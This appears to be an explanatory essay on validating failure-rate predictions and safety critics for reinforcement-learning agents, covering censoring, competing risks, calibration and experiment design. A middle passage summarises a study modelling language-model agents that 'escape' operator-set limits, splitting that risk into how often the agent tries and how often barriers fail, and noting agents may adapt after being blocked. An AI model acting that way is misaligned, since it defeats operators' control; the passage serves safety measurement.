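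Even tiny probabilities matter over long horizons. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) modelled a self-driving car that moves between normal driving, hazards it recognises, hazards it overlooks, and an accident in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. They used drone recordings of German highways to estimate that a hazard occurs about every 18 seconds. They first assumed that the car always avoids an accident if it recognises the hazard immediately. If the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, its probability of an accident in the model was almost 2% over 9,100 hours of driving.

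They then gave each correctly recognised hazard a one-in-a-million chance of ending in an accident, and the probability rose above 80%, because the car meets well over a million hazards in that time. Changing how long a hazard stayed overlooked made no visible difference. These figures are calculations, and there is no accident count to check them against. They do show that validating this model would require a very accurate estimate of the chance that a recognised hazard ends in an accident, but only a rough estimate of the probability that determines how long a hazard stays overlooked.

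### Hidden variation between episodes

Popov and colleagues also assume that the distributions in their model stay the same over time, which they call a simplification. If conditions vary, the correct average hazard is not enough to predict the failure rate. The even mixture of calm walks and gusty ones with a 4% push probability starts with the same 2% average hazard as the steady edge, but its failure rate is 16.8%, not 18.3%.

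The probability of surviving l steps, (1 − q)ˡ, is a convex function of the per-step hazard q, so its average over varying conditions is at least as high as its value at the average hazard. A measure that uses the average hazard therefore overestimates failures whenever q varies between episodes but stays constant within each one.

The failure rate depends on how long the conditions last. If the wind changed at random before every step, with calm and gusty steps equally likely, the failure rate would be exactly 18.3%. The two situations can't be distinguished from a log that records only the total number of pushes. The failure count doesn't help much either, because the gap between 18.3% and 16.8% reaches two standard errors only after about 2,400 walks.

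The noise in the count also grows if many episodes share the same conditions. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 walks in 20 batches of 50, and each batch is calm or gusty with equal probability. A calm batch has no falls and a gusty one has about 17. The expected total is still 168 falls, but its standard deviation is 39, compared with 12 if the wind were drawn separately for each walk. The 1,000 walks provide about as much information on the overall failure rate as 92 independent ones.

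A clustered standard error accounts for correlation between outcomes in the same batch. It adds to the usual variance the products of the deviations from the mean for every pair of outcomes in a batch. If those outcomes tend to go the same way, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the method to language-model tests that ask several questions about the same passage. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered error was 1.34 points and the ordinary error was 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was 0.51 and the ordinary error was 0.46. The correction can therefore be large or small, and the evaluator needs to know which episodes shared conditions to calculate it.

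Shared conditions also change the chance that at least one of several agents fails. Ten agents on the edge each have a 16.8% chance of falling, whether or not they share the same wind. If each has its own wind, the chance that at least one falls is 84%. If all ten have the same wind, it is 49%, because none of them can fall on a calm day. Bouke (2026) points out in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* that the independence formula, 1 − (1 − F)ᴺ for N agents that each fail with probability F, can be wrong even when the agents do not communicate, because a common environment or underlying model can make them fail together.

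Repeating an episode under the same conditions can reveal variation that a single run can't. Two edge walks in the same wind both survive 72.1% of the time. If the wind made no difference, this would be the square of the single-walk survival rate, 0.832², or 69.3%. The 72.1% is also exactly the chance that a single walk lasts twenty steps, since two ten-step walks at a constant hazard carry the same total risk as one twenty-step walk. The matching single walk would be shorter than twenty steps if the hazard rose during a walk, because later steps would be more dangerous, and longer if the hazard fell.

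Zhao uses this relation to examine whether the hazard of AI agents really declines during a task. The data are repeated runs published by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. If the hazard declines, the matching task should be more than twice as long, but no model gave clear evidence of this. For the five most capable models in the older of two data releases, the matching task was less than twice as long, which suggests a rising hazard.

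That second finding is less secure. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models showed the same pattern when Zhao used all eligible tasks, but none did so clearly when he kept only tasks that people had been timed on. Runs launched together may also succeed or fail together for technical reasons, which would look like a rising hazard, so Zhao repeated the analysis with pairs from different batches. The interpretation also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one that continues, which is true by construction on the edge but doubtful for programming tasks of different kinds.

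### Time limits and competing endings

Many evaluations stop an episode after a fixed number of steps. If the hazard measure uses the same horizon, an agent still running at the limit counts as not having failed. Otherwise, that agent's outcome is censored, meaning the evaluator knows only that the agent had not failed when observation stopped.

Suppose an evaluator wants the ten-step failure rate from 1,000 edge walks, 500 limited to five steps and 500 to ten. About 140 walks end in a fall. Dividing by 1,000 gives 14.0%, which is too low because it counts every walk stopped at the five-step limit as safe for all ten steps. Leaving out the 452 walks that reached the five-step limit gives 25.5%, which is too high because it removes the five-step group's survivors but keeps its falls.

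The Kaplan–Meier estimator includes each walk for as long as it is under observation. At each step, it divides the number of failures by the number of walks still under observation and subtracts the result from one to get the share that survives. It then multiplies these shares across steps. On average, this gives the correct 18.3%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* applies the method to agents that have not made their claim by step 20. It also fits a logistic regression to the individual steps, with a separate baseline for each step number, to estimate how experimental conditions change the hazard.

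These methods assume that the reason for stopping is unrelated to the risk. A limit fixed in advance satisfies this assumption. If an operator instead stops walks when the wind rises, the walks that continue are calmer than the ones that stopped, and the estimated failure rate is too low. An agent that knows its limit may also behave differently as the limit approaches. Bouke notes that the estimate is then still valid for that limit but does not apply to other limits.

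An episode can also end because the agent succeeds or stops safely. These are competing endings, since after either one the episode can no longer fail. Bouke models a language-model agent that makes repeated attempts at a task. Each attempt may end the run in success, a safe stop or an "escape", which is an action with effects outside the limits its operator set. Let eₜ be the probability of escape at attempt t, given that the run is still going, and let hₜ be the probability of any ending at that attempt. The probability of escape within K attempts, called the cumulative incidence, is

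F(K) = Σₜ₌₁ᴷ eₜ · Πⱼ₌₁ᵗ⁻¹ (1 − hⱼ).

Each term is the probability that the run reaches attempt t, multiplied by the probability that it escapes there. With constant hazards, the sum is (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)ᴷ]. If escape and success each have a 1% probability per attempt and nothing else can end the run, then h is 2%. Over ten attempts, 18.3% of runs end, half of them in escape, so the probability of escape is 9.1% (Bouke's figure is 9.2%). If both probabilities are 10%, the same formula gives 44.6%. With unlimited attempts, half the runs would end in escape in both cases, because escape and success are equally likely at each attempt. The results differ after ten attempts because most runs in the first case are still unfinished.

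A policy's failure rate can therefore change even if its per-step hazard does not. If escape stays at 1% per attempt but success rises from 1% to 10%, the ten-attempt escape rate falls from 9.1% to 6.3%, because the agent spends less time at risk. A measure that correctly predicts the per-step hazard but doesn't account for the agent succeeding sooner would overestimate the number of failures.

Treating successes as censored causes a different error. With both hazards at 10%, Kaplan–Meier would then give an escape probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. This is the probability of escape if success were impossible and the agent kept trying, whereas the observed share is 44.6%. The Aalen–Johansen estimator avoids this error by using the observed shares for each type of ending in the cumulative incidence formula. It requires a record of how and when each run ended, and Bouke's audit of published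 agent evaluations found that few include one.

### Bad luck and the policy's fault

Bouke also writes the escape hazard as the probability that the agent attempts something outside its limits times the probability that the environment lets the attempt succeed. An agent that tries at 20% of steps against a barrier that fails 5% of the time has an escape hazard of 1%, the same as an agent that tries at 1% of steps with no barrier. The two agents could have identical failure rates even though the first is far more dangerous in a new environment. Bouke cautions that the two factors do not cleanly separate agent from environment, because an agent may change what it tries after the barrier has blocked it.

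*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to trace a failure to particular decisions when actions have several possible outcomes but no stated probabilities. In the paper, a state is safe if some policy can avoid failure from there whatever the outcomes. A fault is a decision that takes the agent from a safe state into one where no policy can guarantee avoiding failure. For example, a car commits a fault if it accelerates toward a wall when it could have braked. Being hit by another vehicle is an unavoidable failure if no policy could have ruled it out.

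The definition of safety resembles the hazard recursion, but it uses the worst value over next states instead of the average. A policy's value in a state is 1 if any possible run leads to failure and 0 otherwise. Faults can be found by working backwards through a failed run and checking at each state whether a safe policy existed. If the run started in a safe state, it must have crossed into an unsafe one, and the decision at that crossing is a fault. A run can fail without a fault only if it started in an unsafe state.

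Jain and colleagues tested neural-network policies on puzzles, transport problems and standard control tasks, and found at least one fault in 86% of the failing runs. This figure can't be taken as the share of ordinary failures that are avoidable, because they chose policies known to be unsafe and steered the random outcomes toward failure to find examples quickly. The other 14% weren't necessarily bad luck either, since an exhaustive search for a safe policy can run out of time.

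*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) shows that the best search method from the earlier work can take exponentially long because it keeps revisiting the same states. In the paper's example, a problem with 30 layers has only 62 states but more than a billion paths, and the method has to follow all of them. The paper's replacement starts from a given policy, tries to prove it safe, and changes it only where it finds an unsafe state. Its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, and it was about as fast as the old method on the original tests.

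A less demanding option is to replay the failure in simulation with a cautious reference policy. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) calls a failure avoidable if such a policy would have prevented it. The reference policy has to respond to the traffic, because simply braking hard can cause a rear-end collision. A successful replay shows that a better decision was available in the simulator, but an unsuccessful one doesn't rule this out, since a different policy might have prevented the failure.

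The worst-case definition ignores how likely each outcome is, which is its main drawback for validating a hazard measure. Suppose the agent could take an inland path with no risk. Choosing the edge would be a fault, and every fall could be traced to that choice. Now suppose the inland path has a one-in-a-million chance of a landslide. No policy can guarantee safety, so the definition classifies the start as unsafe and no longer classifies choosing the edge as a fault, even though that choice raises the chance of failure from one in a million to 18.3%.

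If the transition probabilities are known, we can instead compare the policy's hazard with the lowest hazard any policy could achieve from the same state. The standard recursion gives this minimum if we take the smallest value over the available actions instead of averaging over the policy's choices. Here nearly all of the 18.3% is avoidable, though none of it would be if the edge were the only route.

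An on-policy hazard includes both avoidable and unavoidable failures, so the observed count must include both. If unavoidable gusts caused all 183 falls, an evaluator who excluded such falls would count none and conclude that a correct prediction of 18.3% was far too high.

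## How does learning change the failure rate being predicted?

The 18.3% for the edge walk applies to an agent that stays on the edge for all ten steps, which a trained agent may not do. Training changes the agent's actions and therefore the dangers it meets, even if the wind stays the same. A hazard measure that uses the correct push probability can still predict the wrong failure rate if it is calculated for a policy the trained agent doesn't follow.

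### Which policy the hazard describes

Computing a hazard before training requires an assumption about how the agent will act. The Hazard Indicator assumes random moves. Other measures assume that the agent takes the most dangerous available action in every state, or the safest one. On the edge, the worst case is a 100% chance of a fall, since an agent could step over. The best case is close to zero if there is a path far enough inland. The trained policy's failure rate has to lie between these two figures, but they don't show where.

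Earlier work shows how large the differences can be. For the 2024 paper *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker trained one neural-network policy for each of three simple games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road; in Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall; and in Avoidance, an agent shares a grid with two moving obstacles. They computed each probability for the trained policy when it always takes its most likely action, for the same policy when it samples its actions, and for the game with no policy fixed.

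| Game and outcome | Most likely action | Sampled actions | No policy fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: reaches the other side | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collides | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Avoidance: collides within 100 steps | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.0 |

The Freeway row gives a probability of success, and the other two rows give probabilities of failure. Gross and Spieker describe the values in the last column as bounds that do not reflect how the trained policy performs. In Freeway, at least one policy always gets the chicken across, but the trained policy does so only 70% of the time.

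In Crazy Climber, the same network has a collision probability of 1 if it samples its actions and 0 if it doesn't. Because the calculation has no time limit, even a policy with a 0.1% chance of a collision at every step would have a probability of 1, although only 9.5% of its runs would include a collision in the first 100 steps. The difference therefore shows that sampling makes collisions possible, but not how common they would be in an episode of ordinary length. In Avoidance, which has a time limit, the probabilities with and without sampling agree to two decimal places, even though the sampling policy can reach 25 times as many states.

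A model checker computed these probabilities from the known rules of the games, so the table compares hazards with one another, not with counted failures. The results mean that an evaluator must compute the hazard and count failures for the same version of the policy. Developers often train a policy that samples its actions and then switch the sampling off for deployment.

### Seeds, stages of training and exploration

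Training runs that differ only in their seed can produce different policies. The seed fixes the network's starting values and the agent's random choices during exploration, so one agent may find a route early and keep improving it while another never tries it. Suppose one seed produces an agent that walks along the edge, and another produces an agent that walks one row further in, where a fall takes two pushes. The second agent's chance of falling within ten steps is the chance of at least two pushes, 1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹, or 1.6%, compared with 18.3% for the agent on the edge.

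These two agents may earn almost the same reward. Suppose reaching the far end is worth 1, a fall is worth 0, each step discounts the reward by a factor of 0.9, and the inner route takes two extra, safe steps. The expected reward is then 0.285 for the edge and 0.278 for the inner route. An agent could settle on either, and the developers would see nearly identical scores even though one policy falls eleven times as often as the other.

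A measure that assigns both agents a 10% hazard matches their average failure rate but is wrong about each, since one falls nearly twice as often as predicted and the other about a sixth as often. Pooling failures across seeds tests a claim about the training algorithm, however many seeds are run, so an evaluator who wants to test a claim about one deployed policy has to use that policy's own failures.

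The failure rate also changes as a single training run goes on. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, trained agents on Frozen Lake, a standard problem in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 1/3 and otherwise slips to one side. They ran the trained policies 100,000 times to estimate how often the agent fell into a hole and how often it was still on the ice after 100 steps. These are the results for a 4 by 4 lake:

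| Training episodes | Fell into a hole | Still on the ice after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.0% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 11.9% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 1.6% | 71.5% |
| 40 | 0.0% | 22.6% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Between 20 and 30 training episodes, the rate of falls dropped by a factor of seven, although the ice did not change. A hazard that was correct for the policy at 20 episodes would have been far too high ten episodes later. Over the same period, the share of runs that reached the time limit rose from 9.5% to 71.5%, apparently because the agent learned to avoid holes before it learned to find the goal. A run cannot end in both a fall and a timeout, so if both columns describe the same policies, the total failure rate went from 54% to 21%, up to 73%, and then down to 23% and 0.2%. The rate of falls alone would have shown steady improvement throughout.

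More training doesn't always change the failure rate. On a 7 by 7 lake, falls dropped from 5.5% after 10,000 episodes to 1.2% after 15,000 and 0.0% after 20,000, but the share of runs that reached the 200-step limit varied between 5.1% and 8.2% with no clear trend. In cliff walking, where the agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one side, Christensen and colleagues estimated the same 0.7% chance of a fall within 30 steps after 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 episodes, so a hazard that matched the policy at 15,000 episodes would still match it at 25,000.

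Exploration causes some of the failures during training. Suppose the agent on the edge picks a random direction on 10% of its steps, and one direction in four leads over the drop. This adds a 2.5% chance per step of stepping over the edge. If we ignore the other exploratory moves, the agent survives each step with probability 0.98 × 0.975, and its ten-step failure rate is about 37%. An evaluator who compared the correct prediction of 18.3% for the finished policy with the training log would find about twice as many falls as predicted. Agents also tend to explore less as training continues, so the log's overall failure rate is an average over many policies and may match none of them.

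### How a safety critic learns its estimate

A safety critic learns from the agent's experience, so nobody has to write down a policy in advance. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, set out a common method. Their critic is a neural network Q(s, a) that takes a state and an action and gives a number between 0 and 1. Each recorded step contains a state s, an action a, the next state s′ and the next action a′. The critic's training target, known as the Bellman target, is

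- y = 1 if s is a failure state;
- y = γ · Q(s′, a′) otherwise,

where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. The mean of the targets minimises the squared error, so with enough data the estimates should approach the solution of the hazard recursion, except for the factor γ. If γ is 1 and every failure ends the episode, this solution is the probability of ever failing, as Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) note in *Recovery RL*.

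The target for most steps is one of the critic's own estimates. Suppose all estimates start at zero and an agent falls on its seventh step. Training first raises the estimate for the fall, then for the step before it, then for the one before that. An error in one state's estimate spreads to earlier states in the same way.

The discount limits how far back a failure affects the estimates, but it also means they are no longer failure probabilities. With γ = 0.9, a certain failure 50 steps away scores 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, while a 2% chance of failing on the next step scores 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018. The certain failure is therefore rated safer, so discounting can harm discrimination as well as calibration. At the start of the edge walk, the failure probability is 0.183, but a perfectly trained critic would give 0.109 with γ = 0.9 and 0.173 with γ = 0.99.

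The discounted score is the failure probability in an imaginary environment where each step also has a 10% chance of ending the episode harmlessly before the wind blows. An evaluator can test it by discounting failures the same way, counting a fall on step k as 0.9ᵏ of a failure. Comparing 0.109 with the undiscounted failure rate would make a correct critic look badly wrong.

Without a discount or a time limit, however, the probability of eventual failure is often 1 from every state, so the critic gives them all the same value. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by estimating how quickly the probability of survival falls over time. For large t, the probability of surviving t steps from state s is approximately c · φ(s) · λᵗ, where λ is the long-run survival probability per step, φ(s) is the relative safety of state s, and c is a constant.

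On the edge, the long-run rate λ is 0.98. The agent one row further in has the same long-run rate, because one push puts it on the edge, but its ten-step failure rate is only 1.6%. A long-run rate alone is therefore not enough to predict failures in short episodes. Strictly, the theory assumes that an agent can get from any safe state to any other, which these walks don't allow.

Another error arises because a failed run leaves no later data. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) examines critics that use the states an agent later visits to learn its probability of reaching a goal. It finds that they systematically overestimate this probability when failure ends the episode. If 1,000 agents set out along the edge, about 817 reach the far end. The rest fail and leave no later positions, so every position recorded after ten steps is at the far end. A method that learned only from the distribution of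 these positions would treat arrival as certain. The paper's correction adds back the share of runs that failure removed.

### Whose failures are in the data?

A critic that learns from the whole training history mixes the behaviour of many policies. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that such a critic can be too pessimistic, because even a cautious action looks dangerous if the agent that took it then did something reckless. Suppose half the recorded edge walks come from the exploring agent, with its 37% failure rate, and half from the finished policy. A critic that learned from these outcomes would predict a 27% chance of failure at the start of the walk, but the correct figure for the finished policy is 18.3%.

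They solve this by collecting new episodes during training with a filter that blocks any action whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. The critic learns from these episodes, so its hazard estimate applies to the agent and filter together. An evaluator therefore also has to keep the filter on when counting failures.

*Recovery RL* uses a different target, which averages over the next actions the current policy would take instead of using the recorded next action. A record that action a in state s led to state s′ is valid whatever policy produced it, so the critic can be trained on old steps without including the old agent's later mistakes in its estimates. This works only if the critic's estimates for the new actions are good, and its training data may contain very few examples of them.

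Direct outcome labels are harder to update. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) label each state of a simulated four-legged robot by whether the episode continued for the next H steps or ended in a failure, then train a critic to predict these labels. The labels are real outcomes, but they come from an earlier policy, and a better policy might have recovered.

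Ju and colleagues also point out that failures become rare as the policy improves, so the critic trains mostly on safe states and may forget earlier kinds of failure. They keep a separate store of unsafe examples and draw a fixed proportion of each training batch from it. They expect this to help maintain calibration and reduce missed failures.

Drawing a fixed proportion of each batch from the unsafe store should help the critic recognise danger, but it also changes what the critic's output means. Suppose that 1% of states lead to failure and half of each batch comes from the unsafe store. The odds of failure in the training data are then 99 times the real odds. If nothing else in the training affected the estimates, a critic that fitted this data perfectly would give 50% for a state with a 1% hazard and 9% for a state with a 0.1% hazard. The ranking would be correct, and dividing the odds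 by 99 would recover the real probabilities. But the right factor changes whenever the policy's failure rate does, so a correction fitted at one stage of training would be wrong at the next.

In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) first train a critic on accident records from several environments, then adapt it to a new one. They state that the critic is initially calibrated to the policy that collected the data. Because the records are largely failures, they expect the critic to start out pessimistic and become less so as it learns from the new policy. Their experiments compare rewards and numbers of violations, which don't directly show whether the critic's probabilities became correct.

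Keeping part of the agent's behaviour fixed can reduce the dependence on the policy. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), an agent crosses a grid city by choosing among options, which are fixed behaviours such as heading left until the next junction. A critic estimates the probability that an option finishes safely. Training changes which options the agent chooses but not what happens within an option, so the correct estimate for each option stays the same. The failure rate of a whole trip still depends on which options the agent combines.

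This independence relies on the Markov assumption. On one of their maps, the agent has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of taking the one it would have selected. The agent observes its position and whether it is school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route, but not its previous action. If the critic has the same inputs, its estimate for turning left at a junction averages over arrivals from different directions. The mix of directions depends on which options the agent chose earlier, so the correct average can still shift during training.

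### Deliberate overestimation

Some critics are designed to overestimate risk. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) add a term to the critic's training objective that raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the data. The estimate rises most for actions that the policy favours but that have little data behind them. In tests on simulated robots and navigation tasks, they report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures during training than with earlier methods.

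They also derive an upper bound on the failure probability of the next policy, which holds with high probability:

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the failure probability the designers allow, ζ is the sampling error in the previous policy's failure rate, and Δ is the average overestimate. The last term accounts for the change of policy, where δ limits how far one update can move the policy and ε is the largest average effect of the new policy's choices on the risk in any state.

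This term can be very large. If δ and ε are both 0.01, it is about 0.13 with γ = 0.9 but 14 with γ = 0.99. In the second case, unless the overestimate cancels the term, the bound is above 1 and excludes no possible failure rate. Reducing the term to 0.13 with γ = 0.99 would require a limit δ about 12,000 times smaller. A discount low enough to make the bound informative also gives distant failures almost no weight in the critic's estimates.

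Bharadhwaj and colleagues still observed quite a few failures when they set the allowed probability of failure to zero. They attribute these mainly to large errors in the critic early in training, which the theory doesn't account for precisely. The average number of failures per episode dropped below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes, so the critic was least reliable during the period when the agent failed most often.

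### What recent tests measure

Jang and colleagues argue that learned critics generally provide substitutes for the safety probability and are not calibrated to it. Much of the recent evidence for critics concerns their usefulness. Ascari and colleagues report that a critic trained alongside the policy reduced violations on their larger map by 87% compared with the same kind of agent without a shield. As evidence of the critic's accuracy, they present coloured maps of its estimates, which mark the expected danger zones. Such maps can show that the critic ranks places sensibly, but not whether options with an estimated 20% risk fail 20% of the time.

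*SEVI* (2026), a system for training robots on real tasks, uses "calibration" to mean choosing thresholds. The researchers used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set a risk threshold for each of three tasks, at 0.44, 0.61 and 0.65, along with a threshold for uncertainty. They kept both fixed while the policy continued to learn. Because they chose the runs so that half were failures, the failure rate in this set doesn't measure how often the robot fails in use. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task. This is reassuring for operators, but, as with the Hazard Indicator's thresholds, it makes success weak evidence about calibration.

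*Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) measures the calibration error of a critic that predicts the failures of language-model agents, both before and after rescaling the critic's probabilities. When the rescaled probability exceeds 0.6, the system either undoes the agent's last action and lets it try again or gives it a warning. As the title indicates, accurate predictions don't guarantee that such interventions prevent failures. Adding these interventions also creates a new policy, but the calibration measured beforehand describes the agent without them.

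### Training against the measure

Statisticians call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it describes. Hazard measures are often performative, because developers use them to shape the policy. In *Recovery RL*, a second policy takes over when the critic's risk estimate is too high, and this policy is trained to minimise that same estimate. Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample up to 100 actions and pick the one with the lowest estimated risk. Developers make a similar choice when they deploy the version of a policy with the lowest estimated hazard. All these methods favour low estimates, which can result from low risk or from errors in the measure.

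Suppose a critic gives a 1% chance of a fall for a stretch of path where the true chance is 30%. If only 1% of the walks in a validation experiment cross that stretch, the observed failure rate is only about 0.3 percentage points higher than predicted, so nobody notices the error and the critic passes validation. The developers then train a new policy to minimise the same critic's estimate, and the new policy crosses that stretch on every walk. The failure rate is now 29 percentage points higher than predicted.

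Choosing among finished policies produces a milder form of the same effect. Suppose 20 policies have true failure rates that average 10% with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the measure adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. If both the rates and the errors are normally distributed, the lowest predicted hazard will average about 2.1%, but the policy that has it will fail about 6.0% of the time on average. That is better than the average policy but almost three times the predicted rate, even though the measure is unbiased over all 20 policies.

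Jang and colleagues saw signs of this in an experiment where a robot arm picked up a bowl of almonds and poured them into a pan. They trained a policy to imitate human demonstrations, and trained a critic on 150 successful and 203 failed attempts. At each step, the policy proposed 50 actions, the critic ranked them by safety, and the robot carried out the action at a chosen rank. Higher-ranked actions generally led to more success and fewer spills, but the top-ranked action was an exception, and the tenth-ranked worked best. They explain that the top-ranked action is more likely to be unlike anything in the data, so its score is less reliable. With only 20 trials per setting, the standard error is around 10 percentage points for middling rates, so chance may account for part of the difference.

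They also report that when the critic and the policy learn together, the critic may overestimate the safety of some regions before the policy has settled. The conservative critic's extra term is meant to counter this kind of error by raising the estimated risk of actions that the policy is likely to choose but the data don't cover. With this term added, the critic's estimates are no longer forecasts of the failure rate.

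The main response is to re-estimate the hazard after each round of training. The developers run the new policy, count its failures and update the measure. On the mistaken stretch of path, 100 walks would produce about 30 falls where the critic predicted one, and the updated critic would steer the next policy elsewhere. Fresh runs of the policy chosen from the 20 would show its 6.0% failure rate, because those runs played no part in the choice.

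Re-estimation works best when each round changes the policy only a little, because the latest data then still cover most of what the new policy does. After a large change, the agent may leave one dangerous path for another. If the developers then discard the old data, the estimate for the first path can fall again, and a later policy may return to it. Ju and colleagues keep failures in a separate store, which helps prevent this.

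Each round also requires more walks as the policy gets safer, because failures become rarer. For a relative standard error of 20%, the developers need about 110 walks for the agent on the edge and about 1,500 for the agent one row further in.

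## How should a validation experiment be designed?

Running one policy 110 or 1,500 times shows how often that policy fails. Showing that a hazard measure predicts the failure rates of new policies takes more planning. The evaluator needs policies that played no part in building the measure, and predictions that nobody could have adjusted to fit the results. The following order of work provides both:

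1. Define failure, the horizon and the start states.
2. State the claim and the result that would refute it.
3. Freeze the measure.
4. Choose environments and training seeds that nobody used to build or tune it.
5. Compute a prediction for every policy.
6. Run the episodes and count the failures.
7. Score the predictions against simple baselines.
8. Report the result for every policy.

### Before the first episode

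Definitions should be set first because they alone can change the results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) trained agents on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to climb out of a valley, and cut episodes off after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. Shorter cutoffs made average performance look better and hid much of the variation, because they limited how much reward a stuck agent could lose. An evaluator who chose the cutoff after seeing the failures could pick the one that made the measure look best.

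A validation experiment should test a claim specific enough to be refuted. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, points out that no experiment can refute the claim that one method "is better" unless the claim specifies the quantity, the competing method and the conditions. "The hazard measure is informative" is too vague in the same way. For the walk beside the drop, a testable claim would be that, for policies trained by a given algorithm with push probabilities between 1% and 4%, at least nine in ten have an observed-to-expected ratio between 0.8 and 1.25.

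The criterion for refuting a prediction has to allow for chance. If a predicted fall rate of 18.3% is correct, the ratio from 500 walks will lie outside that range only about 2% of the time. If the correct prediction is 1.6%, the evaluator expects just eight falls, and the ratio will lie outside the range about half the time. The safer policies therefore need more walks or a wider range, and the evaluator has to decide which before seeing any results.

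Freezing the measure means saving a dated copy of everything that affects its output, including the estimated push probability, any network weights and any rescaling factor. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) gives an example from another field. It used 200 batches of ratings to fit models of how AI judges rate proposals, then collected 100 new batches. It then froze the fitted parameters and checked whether the new ratings fell within the range simulated from the frozen models. But the new batches contained the same 30 proposals in new orders, so the check supports predictions about new orders, not about new proposals.

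New walks along the same edge by the same agent test the measure only against new pushes. If the developers want to use the measure on other edges and with other agents, the experiment needs edges and training seeds that nobody used to fit or choose it. The experiment also needs policies that differ in risk, because the developers can't tell whether the measure tracks changes in the failure rate if the rate barely changes.

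The evaluator then computes and stores a prediction for each policy. The evaluator may query the policy's choices, as an on-policy hazard requires, but can't use its failures in the test episodes. Other information from the test can enter the prediction less obviously. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between the predicted and real success rates of robot policies. The predictions came from a world model, a network that generates video of what will happen, and GPT-5 judged whether each video showed success. The world model received the first image of each session and the policy's sequence of actions. A forecast made before the session would also have to predict the policy's actions.

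### Running, scoring and reporting

The order of the runs matters if conditions drift. If the wind picks up every afternoon and the evaluator tests one policy in the morning and another after lunch, the second will look more dangerous than it is. Krishnamachari recommends running every alternative in random order within each block of similar conditions. The evaluator should also log the position, action and push at each step, and how each episode ended, because a wrong prediction is very hard to explain from the number of failures alone.

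Comparing the measure with previous failure rates and the other baselines described earlier shows whether it adds anything to what the developers already know. A short trial of the new policy is a harder baseline to beat. Fifty walks by an agent with an 18.3% failure rate give an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 5.5 percentage points. If the measure's predictions for such agents are typically off by more than that, the developers would do better to run fifty walks, provided that failures do little damage.

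A validation experiment should report every policy, including those that learned poorly. Patterson and colleagues found rare catastrophic agents in nearly every environment they tested with DQN, a common deep learning algorithm. In Cliff World, where the agent has to get past a cliff, a small subset of agents learned to jump off immediately in every episode. Some researchers average only the middle half of their training runs, which would remove these agents from the results. These agents are among the most valuable cases for testing a hazard measure, because a measure that gives them a low hazard has failed badly.

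Reporting only the best seed causes the opposite distortion. Clary, Foley and colleagues explain in *Let's Play Again* (2019) that the highest of several variable scores tends to be inflated by luck. A correct prediction for the chosen policy would then look too pessimistic.

### The policy as the unit of evidence

If the evaluator wants to know how well the measure works for agents in general, five hundred walks by one trained agent are one experimental unit observed five hundred times. Counting them as five hundred independent samples is a mistake statisticians call pseudoreplication. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single network run and reports a sample size of a million, even though all the packets share one network layout and one random seed.

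The right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the developers will deploy one finished policy and only want its failure rate, the episodes are the units, as long as they don't share wind or other conditions. If the claim covers policies that nobody has trained yet, each trained policy is one unit, sampled from the policies that training can produce, and running more episodes only measures that policy's failure rate more precisely.

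The design effect puts a number on the loss of information. For m episodes per seed and a within-seed correlation ρ, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The correlation is the share of the total variance in outcomes that comes from differences between seeds. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for students taught in groups. With 20 seeds, 500 episodes per seed and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.02, or about 11, so the 10,000 episodes provide about as much information as 910 independent ones. The 95% interval for an average failure rate of 10% is then about plus or minus 2.1 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if all the episodes are treated as independent.

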